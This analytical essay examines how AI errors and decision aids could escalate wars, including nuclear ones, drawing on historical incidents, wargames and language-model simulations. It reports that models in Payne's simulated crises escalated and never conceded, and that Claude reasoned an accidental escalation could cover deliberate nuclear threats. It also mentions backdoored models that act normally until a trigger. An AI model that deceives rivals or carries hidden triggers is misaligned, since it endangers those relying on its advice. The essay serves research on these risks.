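Lin-Greenberg cites the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, among others, for the view that technology affects escalation through the people who decide how to use it and how to react to it. In her 2019 study of the Cold War, Talmadge argues that new technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly predicts that human decisions will remain central to managing crises even when algorithms inform them. On this view, the aims of the victim's government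 are a better guide to its response than the kind of weapon used.

### What Iran did after Flight 655

Iran's leaders did not believe that the Vincennes had shot down Flight 655 by mistake. The Forge reports that Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet Iran did not attack American forces in the Gulf in response, which suggests that believing an attack was deliberate is not enough by itself to cause escalation.

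Iran did not launch a major attack on US forces after the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. About two weeks later, it accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and the fighting stopped in August. Iran had been losing ground for months and was running short of money and volunteers. Some historians think its leaders also mistook the shootdown for a deliberate attack, and accepted the ceasefire partly because they concluded that the United States would do whatever it took to prevent an Iranian victory.

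Iran sued the United States over the shootdown at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay the victims' families about $62 million without accepting legal liability. The Forge uses the shootdown as an example of machine error leading to "heightened enmity and escalation". The enmity is clear, since Iranian leaders still bring up the shootdown, but there is little evidence of military escalation.

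Covert revenge is harder to rule out. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

Flight 655 therefore supports the sceptics, though less strongly than it first appears, because Iran was exhausted and faced a far stronger navy. A government with more soldiers, more money and a realistic chance of success might have acted differently on the same belief.

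### If Americans had boarded the Chinese ship

China in 2026 is such a government, so the boarding that American forces nearly carried out is a harder test. A similar dispute in 1993 gives some idea of what might have happened. The United States wrongly believed that the Yinhe, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. China demanded an apology, the United States refused, and neither side used force.

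A peaceful boarding in 2026 would probably have led to another angry dispute. Once the search had exposed the mistake, China would have had little reason to risk a war over a ship it could get back. It could have responded in many smaller ways, such as detaining an American vessel or giving Iran more help.

But China had consented to the Yinhe inspection after weeks of talks, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded without consent or talks. If the crew had resisted and several had died, Beijing would have faced public anger like that after the Belgrade bombing, but with a much stronger navy than it had then. The outcome would have depended heavily on what happened on board in the first few minutes.

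Blaming the chatbot would have explained why American officers believed the report, but people had still chosen to send the boarding party. Chinese officials might also have doubted that the United States would risk a confrontation without checking a chatbot's answer.

### Does the record hold in a faster war?

Time helped keep several past mistakes from escalating. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020 before admitting it. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Clinton and Jiang had a week to cool down before they spoke. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission. Lin-Greenberg quotes minutes from that day, 27 October 1962, in which President Kennedy favoured destroying the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The two governments settled the next day,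 before that happened.

CNAS (2021) argues that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. An explanation that an attack was a mistake is too late to prevent a military response if it arrives after the other side's forces have responded. The attacker may also need days to find out that its software was wrong.

Sceptics rightly point out that faster weapons don't force a cabinet to meet sooner. If a drone mistakenly sinks a neutral ship in peacetime, the ship's government can still take a week to decide how to respond. Speed is much more dangerous once two armed forces are fighting, because local commanders then have authority to shoot back and each new attack makes any explanation of the previous one less relevant.

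Past restraint would also be less reassuring if there were more mistakes. Lawfare warns that AI can create new sources of error in war and also magnify old ones, because it lets a person engage more targets. If each of 20 grave mistakes had a 5% chance of widening a war, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them did, so 20 cases without escalation can't rule out a 5% risk per mistake. Even at a 1% risk per mistake, 200 independent mistakes would have an 87% chance of causing at least one wider war.

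The Forge offers the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan as an example of errors that made one another worse. It says that Azerbaijani drone operators, with a narrow camera view and too much data, hit civilian areas by mistake, and that the two sides then struck each other's towns. The sequence is plausible, but both sides also fired ordinary artillery and rockets at towns, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation began with drone errors.

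### How people respond in wargames

Wargames let researchers change one fact about an attack and see whether the response changes. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

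Four teams learned that Katunia had shot down an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it had shot down a crewed aircraft, killing all four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise the same.

| Teams that... | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew killed (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
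| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The experiment was small, with only seven teams, but the split over strikes is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew, the probability that all three would be in the group that lost a crew by chance is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

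Two of the three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes even though they had discussed the danger of unwanted escalation. The teams that lost a drone chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

Real events often follow the same pattern. Russia ignored the loss of a drone to Turkish fire in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. President Trump held back after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, explaining that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. But deaths do not always lead to retaliation. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon sent a large naval force but ordered no strike.

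The Forge argues that drones can still make escalation more likely, because commanders take greater risks when no lives are at stake. Its example is a Russian fighter that collided with an American Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on it. Both arguments can be right. If drones cut the chance of escalation after each shootdown by three quarters but lead to five times as many shootdowns, the total risk rises by a quarter.

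Lin-Greenberg's finding also concerns whether the lost aircraft had a crew, not whether the weapon that destroyed it did. It gives some reason to expect restraint if one side's software mistakenly shoots down a drone, but none if an uncrewed weapon mistakenly kills a ship's crew. Katunia also never said in the games that it had fired by mistake, so the games don't show whether an apology would have kept the three teams from recommending strikes.

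*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame set in a future Asia where autonomous systems were common. Players acted for the United States, China and other countries in the region. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve, a signal that an opponent could easily miss or misread.

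DefenceTalk, which reprinted some of RAND's findings, notes that deterrence used to depend mainly on people understanding other people. Now people must also predict what an opponent's machines will do, and those machines must interpret people and one another, a combination most commanders have not fully practised for.

One RAND game can show that fast systems could cause escalation, but not how often they would. Wong and colleagues, who ran the game, called for more games with more scenarios. Teams in Lin-Greenberg's games showed restraint, but this doesn't contradict the RAND result, because they faced no live opponent and had half an hour to talk before anything else happened.

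### How language models respond in wargames

Researchers have also had language models play the part of governments. In an early test from 2024, Rivera and colleagues used five models to simulate 14-day crises among eight invented countries. Every model escalated at first, and none reduced the conflict over the course of a simulation. The model that escalated most had not gone through the usual training in which people reward better answers.

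In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment to test whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version of the game ten times. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for a step such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

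Some versions used a lower temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Others kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, asking the model to think about risk or de-escalation before acting.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
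| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Asked to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asked to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions in its ten games, and the version with the de-escalation request produced none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results show that a user can easily change a model's advice by asking it to de-escalate, but not that the calmer advice was better, because the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

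If changing a few words can make a model's advice much less aggressive, careless wording could also make it more aggressive. An officer who types "options to restore deterrence" may get a different list from one who types "options to prevent a wider war", and may not realise that the wording made the difference.

### Accidents and deadlines in Payne's simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. To create accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

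Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the side that had one sometimes tried to exploit it. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent would see both as part of the same plan. If a real government reasoned this way, its rivals would have good reason to distrust its next claim of an accident.

The damage an accident did depended on how far the crisis had already escalated. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice turned its already extreme moves into one. Before one of these accidents, it had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

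No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in any of the games, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which happened 6.9% of the time. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 also became far more aggressive in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900. The deadline set the turn on which the game would end, so a losing side had to act before then or accept defeat. This is unlike the time pressure on a watch officer, and Payne did not test whether the models chose differently when they had less time to think. He notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines,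 which could account for part of the change.

### What the simulations can't show about governments

Payne's rules probably encouraged escalation. Every game produced a winner, and the instructions for some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. Real leaders can leave a dispute unresolved for decades, as China and the United States have done over Taiwan.

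Models also face no pressure from voters, frightened families or generals who threaten to resign. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that models have no data on fighting a nuclear war, and that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on politics. Human strategists lack this data too, but they know they would have to live with the results. Payne himself cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

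The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how a government would respond to a mistaken attack, but better evidence of the advice its staff might receive from models. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also argues that the main issue is how models change the way people think about escalation, not whether machines make the launch decision.

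Suppose the neighbour's staff have an hour to brief their president after the frigate shoots down the patrol plane, and they ask a model for five options. If it behaves like the models in Payne's games, it may list five levels of pressure and leave out accepting an apology. The victim's staff could then fall into the triage trap too, judging all five options carefully without ever considering the response most likely to end the crisis.

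Nobody knows how readily a president's advisers would follow the model's first choice. Many military cadets gave way to a robot assistant on a moral dilemma, and a decision about retaliation is similar because the right answer can't be looked up. But a president's advisers are older than the cadets, argue among themselves and have their own views of the opponent.

Experts may be more cautious if they know that AI was involved. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments, they were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that AI was involved. The president of a country that had been attacked could also be unaware of it if a model drafted the government's assessment of why the attack had happened and nobody told the president.

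## How could a conventional error bring nuclear weapons into play?

A conventional error is most dangerous when it makes a nuclear-armed government believe that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons or come under nuclear attack. An attacker might hit missiles, radars or satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could make a government doubt that it could still retaliate. A fast campaign could leave leaders only minutes to interpret an ambiguous warning. In all these cases, people could still make every important decision. No conventional war between nuclear powers has yet led to nuclear use, so the evidence is mostly reasoning, false alarms and a few recent confrontations.

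### Posen's argument and Johnson's update

Posen wrote about a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. To protect its aircraft, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars, which also helped warn Moscow of nuclear attack. In northern waters, NATO's navies would have hunted Soviet submarines, some of which carried nuclear missiles meant for retaliation. Both operations made sense in a conventional war. But as the Soviet Union lost radars and submarines, its leaders might have concluded that a nuclear attack was coming and used their remaining nuclear weapons before losing them.

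Johnson argues that AI makes this danger worse. It could help conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces, and it could give leaders more information, some of it false, than they can sort through in a crisis. In his view, whether the other side thinks an attack on its nuclear forces would succeed matters more than whether it would. Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated projections. A country could therefore fear losing its missile launchers even if its adversary's software can't find them.

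Johnson also thinks AI could reduce the danger, for instance if better early warning helped China tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. Like Posen, he explains how escalation could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is.

### Weapons and sensors with two jobs

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" to mean the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

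A hypothetical case shows how a targeting error could start nuclear escalation. During a war over Taiwan, American software labels a DF-26 unit as conventional. An officer approves the strike without checking further, but the unit's missiles carry nuclear warheads. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States has begun to destroy their nuclear force, and move the surviving missiles out of their bases to protect them. American analysts see the missiles moving and report that China is preparing to use them. Both governments now have reason to fear a nuclear attack, although neither had planned one.

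The same thing could happen when the attacker identifies the target correctly. The United States might destroy a Russian early-warning radar just to protect its own satellites, but Russia would still lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons why the danger is growing:

- Conventional and cyber weapons pose a greater threat to command and warning systems.
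- The United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations.
- The United States has fewer backup systems than it had in the Cold War, because it cut costs.
- All three countries are developing plans to attack such systems in a conventional war.

Conventional weapons can increasingly threaten shared targets in space or far from the fighting (Acton 2018, *Escalation Through Entanglement*).

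The United States could also misread an attack. Suppose China disables American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past missile defences. Washington might think a nuclear attack was about to follow. Even if it didn't, it might worry about losing the equipment it would need to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles if the war later turned nuclear. It would then have a reason to act before it lost more satellites. In 2018, the US government threatened to consider nuclear retaliation for attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton thinks an opponent might dismiss this threat as a bluff because nuclear retaliation would be so disproportionate.

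Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. This assumption makes misunderstandings more likely, because a general who holds it will probably see an accidental hit on a nuclear missile as the start of a planned campaign.

### What Ukraine's attacks on Russia suggest

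Russia's restraint after Ukrainian attacks on its nuclear forces is evidence against the most alarming version of this argument. In late May 2024, Ukraine sent drones against Russian early-warning radar sites, according to Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025). On 1 June 2025, it attacked aircraft at Russian air bases, including nuclear-capable bombers, with 117 drones launched from trucks hidden inside Russia. Ukraine said it had destroyed 41 aircraft, while analysts at Jane's confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*.

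Keith Kellogg, the American envoy for the war, said risk levels were "going way up" because Ukraine had attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces (*Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation*, Dhaka Tribune). But Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States.

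One operation is too little evidence for such a confident conclusion, and the same attack by the United States could have been much more dangerous. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike next. Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines. The American government may have been less sure of Russian restraint. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza that after the radar attacks the United States had probably hinted that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets.

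### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Many nuclear powers rely for this on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might make them easier to find. Drones could watch for launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Software could combine the data quickly enough to track the weapons almost in real time.

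A government that learned of such tracking might scatter its missiles, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as it detected an attack. Any of these steps would make a conventional error more dangerous. For example, software might mistake a missile submarine for an ordinary attack submarine and send an undersea drone after it. The submarine's government would know only that an enemy was following part of its nuclear force. Acton and colleagues warn that a country may be unable to tell which kind of submarine its enemy is hunting. They add that navies may use undersea drones more aggressively because no crew is at risk.

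Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that tracking will work well enough to disarm a major power. An attacker would need to follow every launcher at once and hit each one before it moved. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel 20 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Small undersea drones have little power and communicate poorly, and monitoring missile submarines would take a very large number of sensors.

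Tracking could still frighten a country long before it worked that well. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an enemy is equally likely to destroy each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

At 90%, the attacker has one chance in 200 of destroying every launcher, so it would be reckless to try. But the defender would expect to have only five launchers left, and the enemy's missile defences might stop their missiles. The defender may therefore prepare for early nuclear use even when the technology is too weak to make an attack worthwhile. The table also treats each launcher separately. If the attacker found a way to see through the camouflage on all of them, the chance of destroying every launcher would be higher.

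### Does second-strike confidence settle the question?

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI depends mainly on how confident governments are in their second-strike capability. A government that fears losing its weapons may accept unreliable AI in its nuclear forces for the sake of speed, but a confident one has little reason to. Horowitz thinks this could explain why American officials show little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted to take the risk.

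This is a useful correction to Johnson because it explains why the same software could be dangerous in one country and do little harm in another. It is also consistent with Russia's restraint after Ukraine attacked its bombers. But if AI-aided tracking makes a government less sure that its missiles would survive, Posen's and Johnson's argument applies again. Much of their disagreement with Horowitz is therefore about how well tracking will work and how accurately governments will judge its performance.

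Shared satellites and radars could also lead to escalation even when a country has a secure second strike. The United States is about as confident as any country that it could retaliate, yet Acton and colleagues fear that it could misread an attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. Horowitz accepts that if nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional war could put nuclear systems at risk.

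### When an alarm comes during a war

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States. A fast conventional campaign does not shorten that flight, but it can leave leaders less time to assess a warning, because they may still be trying to understand one attack when the next three arrive. Suppose a stray missile destroys an early-warning radar, and ten minutes later a satellite detects an apparent launch. Leaders must decide whether the launch is real before anyone can tell them that the enemy hit the radar by mistake.

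Fear of a quick defeat could tempt a government to strike first in a conventional war, and it could also change the government's nuclear plans. Horowitz warns that leaders might decide in advance to launch on warning or to give commanders authority to fire nuclear weapons. He also gives two reasons they might not. Nuclear powers have long planned for defeat in a conventional war, so they would not be wholly unprepared for sudden losses. And if AI detected a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think about it.

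Like the radar alarms discussed earlier, a nuclear attack alarm is more believable when real attacks are more likely. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real nuclear attacks. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a nuclear attack in a given hour | Chance of a false alarm in that hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
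| Conventional war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Conventional war with damaged sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

An officer can correctly dismiss almost every alarm in peacetime, but not in a war. If conventional strikes have damaged the sensors, though, false alarms may be more common than the officer realises. The officer could then be 91% sure of an attack when the evidence justifies only 50%.

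### Four days between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes this as the first drone warfare between them. India reportedly attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Harpy drones and a newer version, the Harop. The invented border clash described earlier involved the same radar-hunting weapons, but the real attacks came in rounds over several days. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which drew on 30 interviews with experts and former officials, found that the escalation was mainly deliberate.

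McClafferty also found that leaders had less time to decide than in earlier crises. On 9 May, the United States received intelligence suggesting that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which raised fears in Washington of nuclear escalation. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and can travel 300 kilometres in five or six minutes.

That night, India struck the Nur Khan airbase, a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. The Stimson Center found no sign that India was aiming at those offices, but a missile that strayed that far could have hit them. RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025) suggests that the pace of strikes near nuclear command sites may have helped convince major powers that the fighting was getting out of control.

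Communication was much slower than the missiles. At 8:45 the next morning, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. They spoke four hours later and agreed on a ceasefire that afternoon. There was also confusion about whether Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, because the defence minister denied reports of it within hours.

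Pakistan has since created a separate force for conventional missiles. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer, told The Week (*A year after Operation Sindoor*, 2026) that Pakistan had recognised the ambiguity of its dual-purpose missiles as a mistake. Pakistan may have had a different reason, since Chauhan speaks for its rival. But the separation should make it easier for India to tell whether a missile is conventional or nuclear.

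### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

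Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than a few missiles (Kania, 2018, *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*). He also knew that Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, although they could detect missiles only later in their flight. Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain.

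Petrov's decision probably mattered less than Kania and Horowitz suggest. Kania writes that an officer who simply trusted the system could have caused a worldwide nuclear war, and Horowitz says war "could have easily resulted", but Petrov could not launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the ground radars would have continued to show no missiles. Still, those leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and the warning would have come at a very bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov kept the false warning from reaching them, and nobody knows what they would have done with it.

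### Would an officer doubt a better system?

Petrov doubted the warning partly because Oko was new and unproven. An officer with a more reliable system would probably find it harder to doubt a warning. Kania thinks an officer today might be considerably less willing to question the machine, and experiments on automation bias support this, since people check a system less when it has usually been right.

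A warning system's good record would also be weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems to the officer. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train AI warning systems on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. Such a system might correctly identify hundreds of test launches and still fail the first time it encountered an unusual reflection.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm might also be weaker today. Johnson notes that some nuclear powers appear willing to consider limited nuclear use, so an officer can't assume that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar data would still help, but only if the officer could see it separately. If software combined it with the satellite data into a single verdict of "attack likely", the officer might never learn that the two disagreed.

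A better system would give fewer false alarms, which could outweigh the danger of officers trusting it more. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms in a decade and officers believe one of them. A new system gives only two, but officers are five times as likely to believe each one. On average, they will still believe one false alarm in a decade, so the new system is no safer in this respect. If it gave only one false alarm in that time, it would halve the danger, even with the officers' greater trust.

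Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and eventually, with experience, about as much as it deserves. This seems plausible for software that tracks ships or vehicles, because staff use it daily and can often find out whether it was right. It is less convincing for nuclear warning, where an officer may never see a serious alarm. Horowitz suggests it might be safer in this job to trust an effective system slightly less than it deserves.

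### What the pledges cover

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz lists these three countries and China as having said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. The list does not include Russia or the four other nuclear-armed states.

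After the agreement between Biden and Xi, the US Congress made it national policy in December 2024 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

Such pledges are useful because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came close to building one. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would have given local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the strongest reason to want such a system and to keep it.

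The pledges do not stop false information from reaching the person who decides. A president who orders retaliation because software wrongly reported an attack has still kept the promise. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, illustrates this with the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded while people were in control throughout. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always passed on claims without questioning the source. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where the data came from.

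In 2022 the United States went further than the agreement with China, promising to keep a person in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. An analyst would therefore have to be involved before a warning reached the White House. But an analyst who accepted the software's warning and passed it on unchanged would meet that commitment. So would an adviser who gave the president a language model's recommendation for a nuclear strike, like those in Payne's simulated crises.

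These pledges do not cover conventional targeting software. In the invented war over Taiwan, the software that mislabelled the DF-26 unit had no part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the United States could have kept every nuclear pledge it had made and still destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles by mistake.

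## What reduces the risk?

The most dependable way to reduce the risk is to have someone check a machine's claim against separate evidence before anyone acts on it. Experiments also support some kinds of training and some changes to displays, although most of the experiments tested civilians. The strictest rules on military AI cover autonomous weapons but leave out software that only advises people, such as the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. Rival governments have no tested agreement for handling AI mistakes, but a 1972 agreement on naval incidents is a promising model.

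### Testing software before people rely on it

Testing can reduce the number of machine errors that people have to catch, but it takes many cases to show that errors are rare. If software passes 3,000 tests without a mistake, testers can be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases. That result applies only to the conditions they tested. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. A force that wanted the same confidence for deserts, cities, coasts and open sea would need 3,000 tests in each, or 12,000 in total.

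To meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new AI models, testers would have to run 400 of those cases a day. A computer can do that quickly, but people must first work out the right answer to each case. They could prepare the cases once and reuse them, as long as no developer trains a model on them.

Test results are most useful when they limit what the software may do. A force could let an aircraft classifier recommend attacks over open sea, where it has tested well, but restrict it to showing raw data near a civilian airport, where nobody has tested it. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon signs a contract, with a standard document that lists the tests, the training data, the suitable uses and the known failures. It argues that design decisions made before a system enters service largely determine how well people can oversee it.

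Even thorough tests can miss sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until it meets a certain trigger and then, for example, targets allied forces. Twelve thousand successful tests could miss this tampering if none of them contained the trigger.

### Training people to expect failures

Letting people experience a machine's failures seems to reduce overreliance more than telling them about failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the software more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though the training did not eliminate overreliance. This fits Skitka's flight experiments, in which students relied too heavily on an aid even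 though they knew it made mistakes.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports try to counter this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A targeting cell could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, but using a copy of the live queue would be safer, because no planted target could then reach a pilot.

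Planted errors would also show whether officers check what they approve. Suppose an officer approves all 20 planted errors. Someone who caught even half of all errors would miss all 20 about once in a million tries, so the officer is almost certainly approving whatever appears. A commander should then look at the officer's workload before blaming them.

Training can make operators too distrustful of AI. An operator who rejects every recommendation will catch every error but discard all the good advice. Trainers should count correct recommendations that people reject as well as wrong ones that they accept. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to do the analysis themselves, which is a reason to practise regularly without it.

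Kahn thinks armed forces may be able to manage these problems better than companies can, because armed forces control how their users train and work. Drivers, by contrast, can start using a car's new automated features without passing an exam.

### Warnings, confidence scores and explanations

Stronger warnings are an easy change, but the evidence that they work is poor. The word "Verify" on the screen did not help the students in Skitka's study, and a driver killed in a Tesla in 2016 had ignored several alerts while watching a film. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and made their alerts more prominent, but American regulators opened a new investigation four months later. When Kahn and colleagues described the case in their study of automation bias, they could not yet tell whether the changes had worked.

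Showing pilots how confident an automated system is in each case has helped them use it better. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots a computer aid for handling ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

Confidence scores don't always improve decisions, though. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from AI. The scores helped them judge when to trust the AI but didn't make their predictions more accurate. People can correct a machine only if they have knowledge it lacks, and a score can't supply that knowledge. The score must also be right, and ARI warns that models used outside the conditions they were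 trained in can give wrong answers with high confidence.

Explanations can make overreliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that decision-support systems should keep a readable record of their reasoning. Such a record would help investigators after a mistake, but an operator who reads a fluent argument for a strike may check the recommendation less.

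Giving targeting staff links to the original evidence is probably safer than giving them an argument for the conclusion. For the site in Minab, a display could have shown the date of the last satellite image, the date someone last confirmed the building's use, and any notes that contradicted the record. No experiment has tested this exact design on targeting staff, but the students in Skitka's study used contrary evidence sensibly once they could not miss it, which suggests the design would help.

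Kahn and colleagues also want designers to keep displays consistent and to explain any changes to existing users. They base this on Boeing and Airbus accidents, which show that even highly trained pilots can misunderstand automation.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

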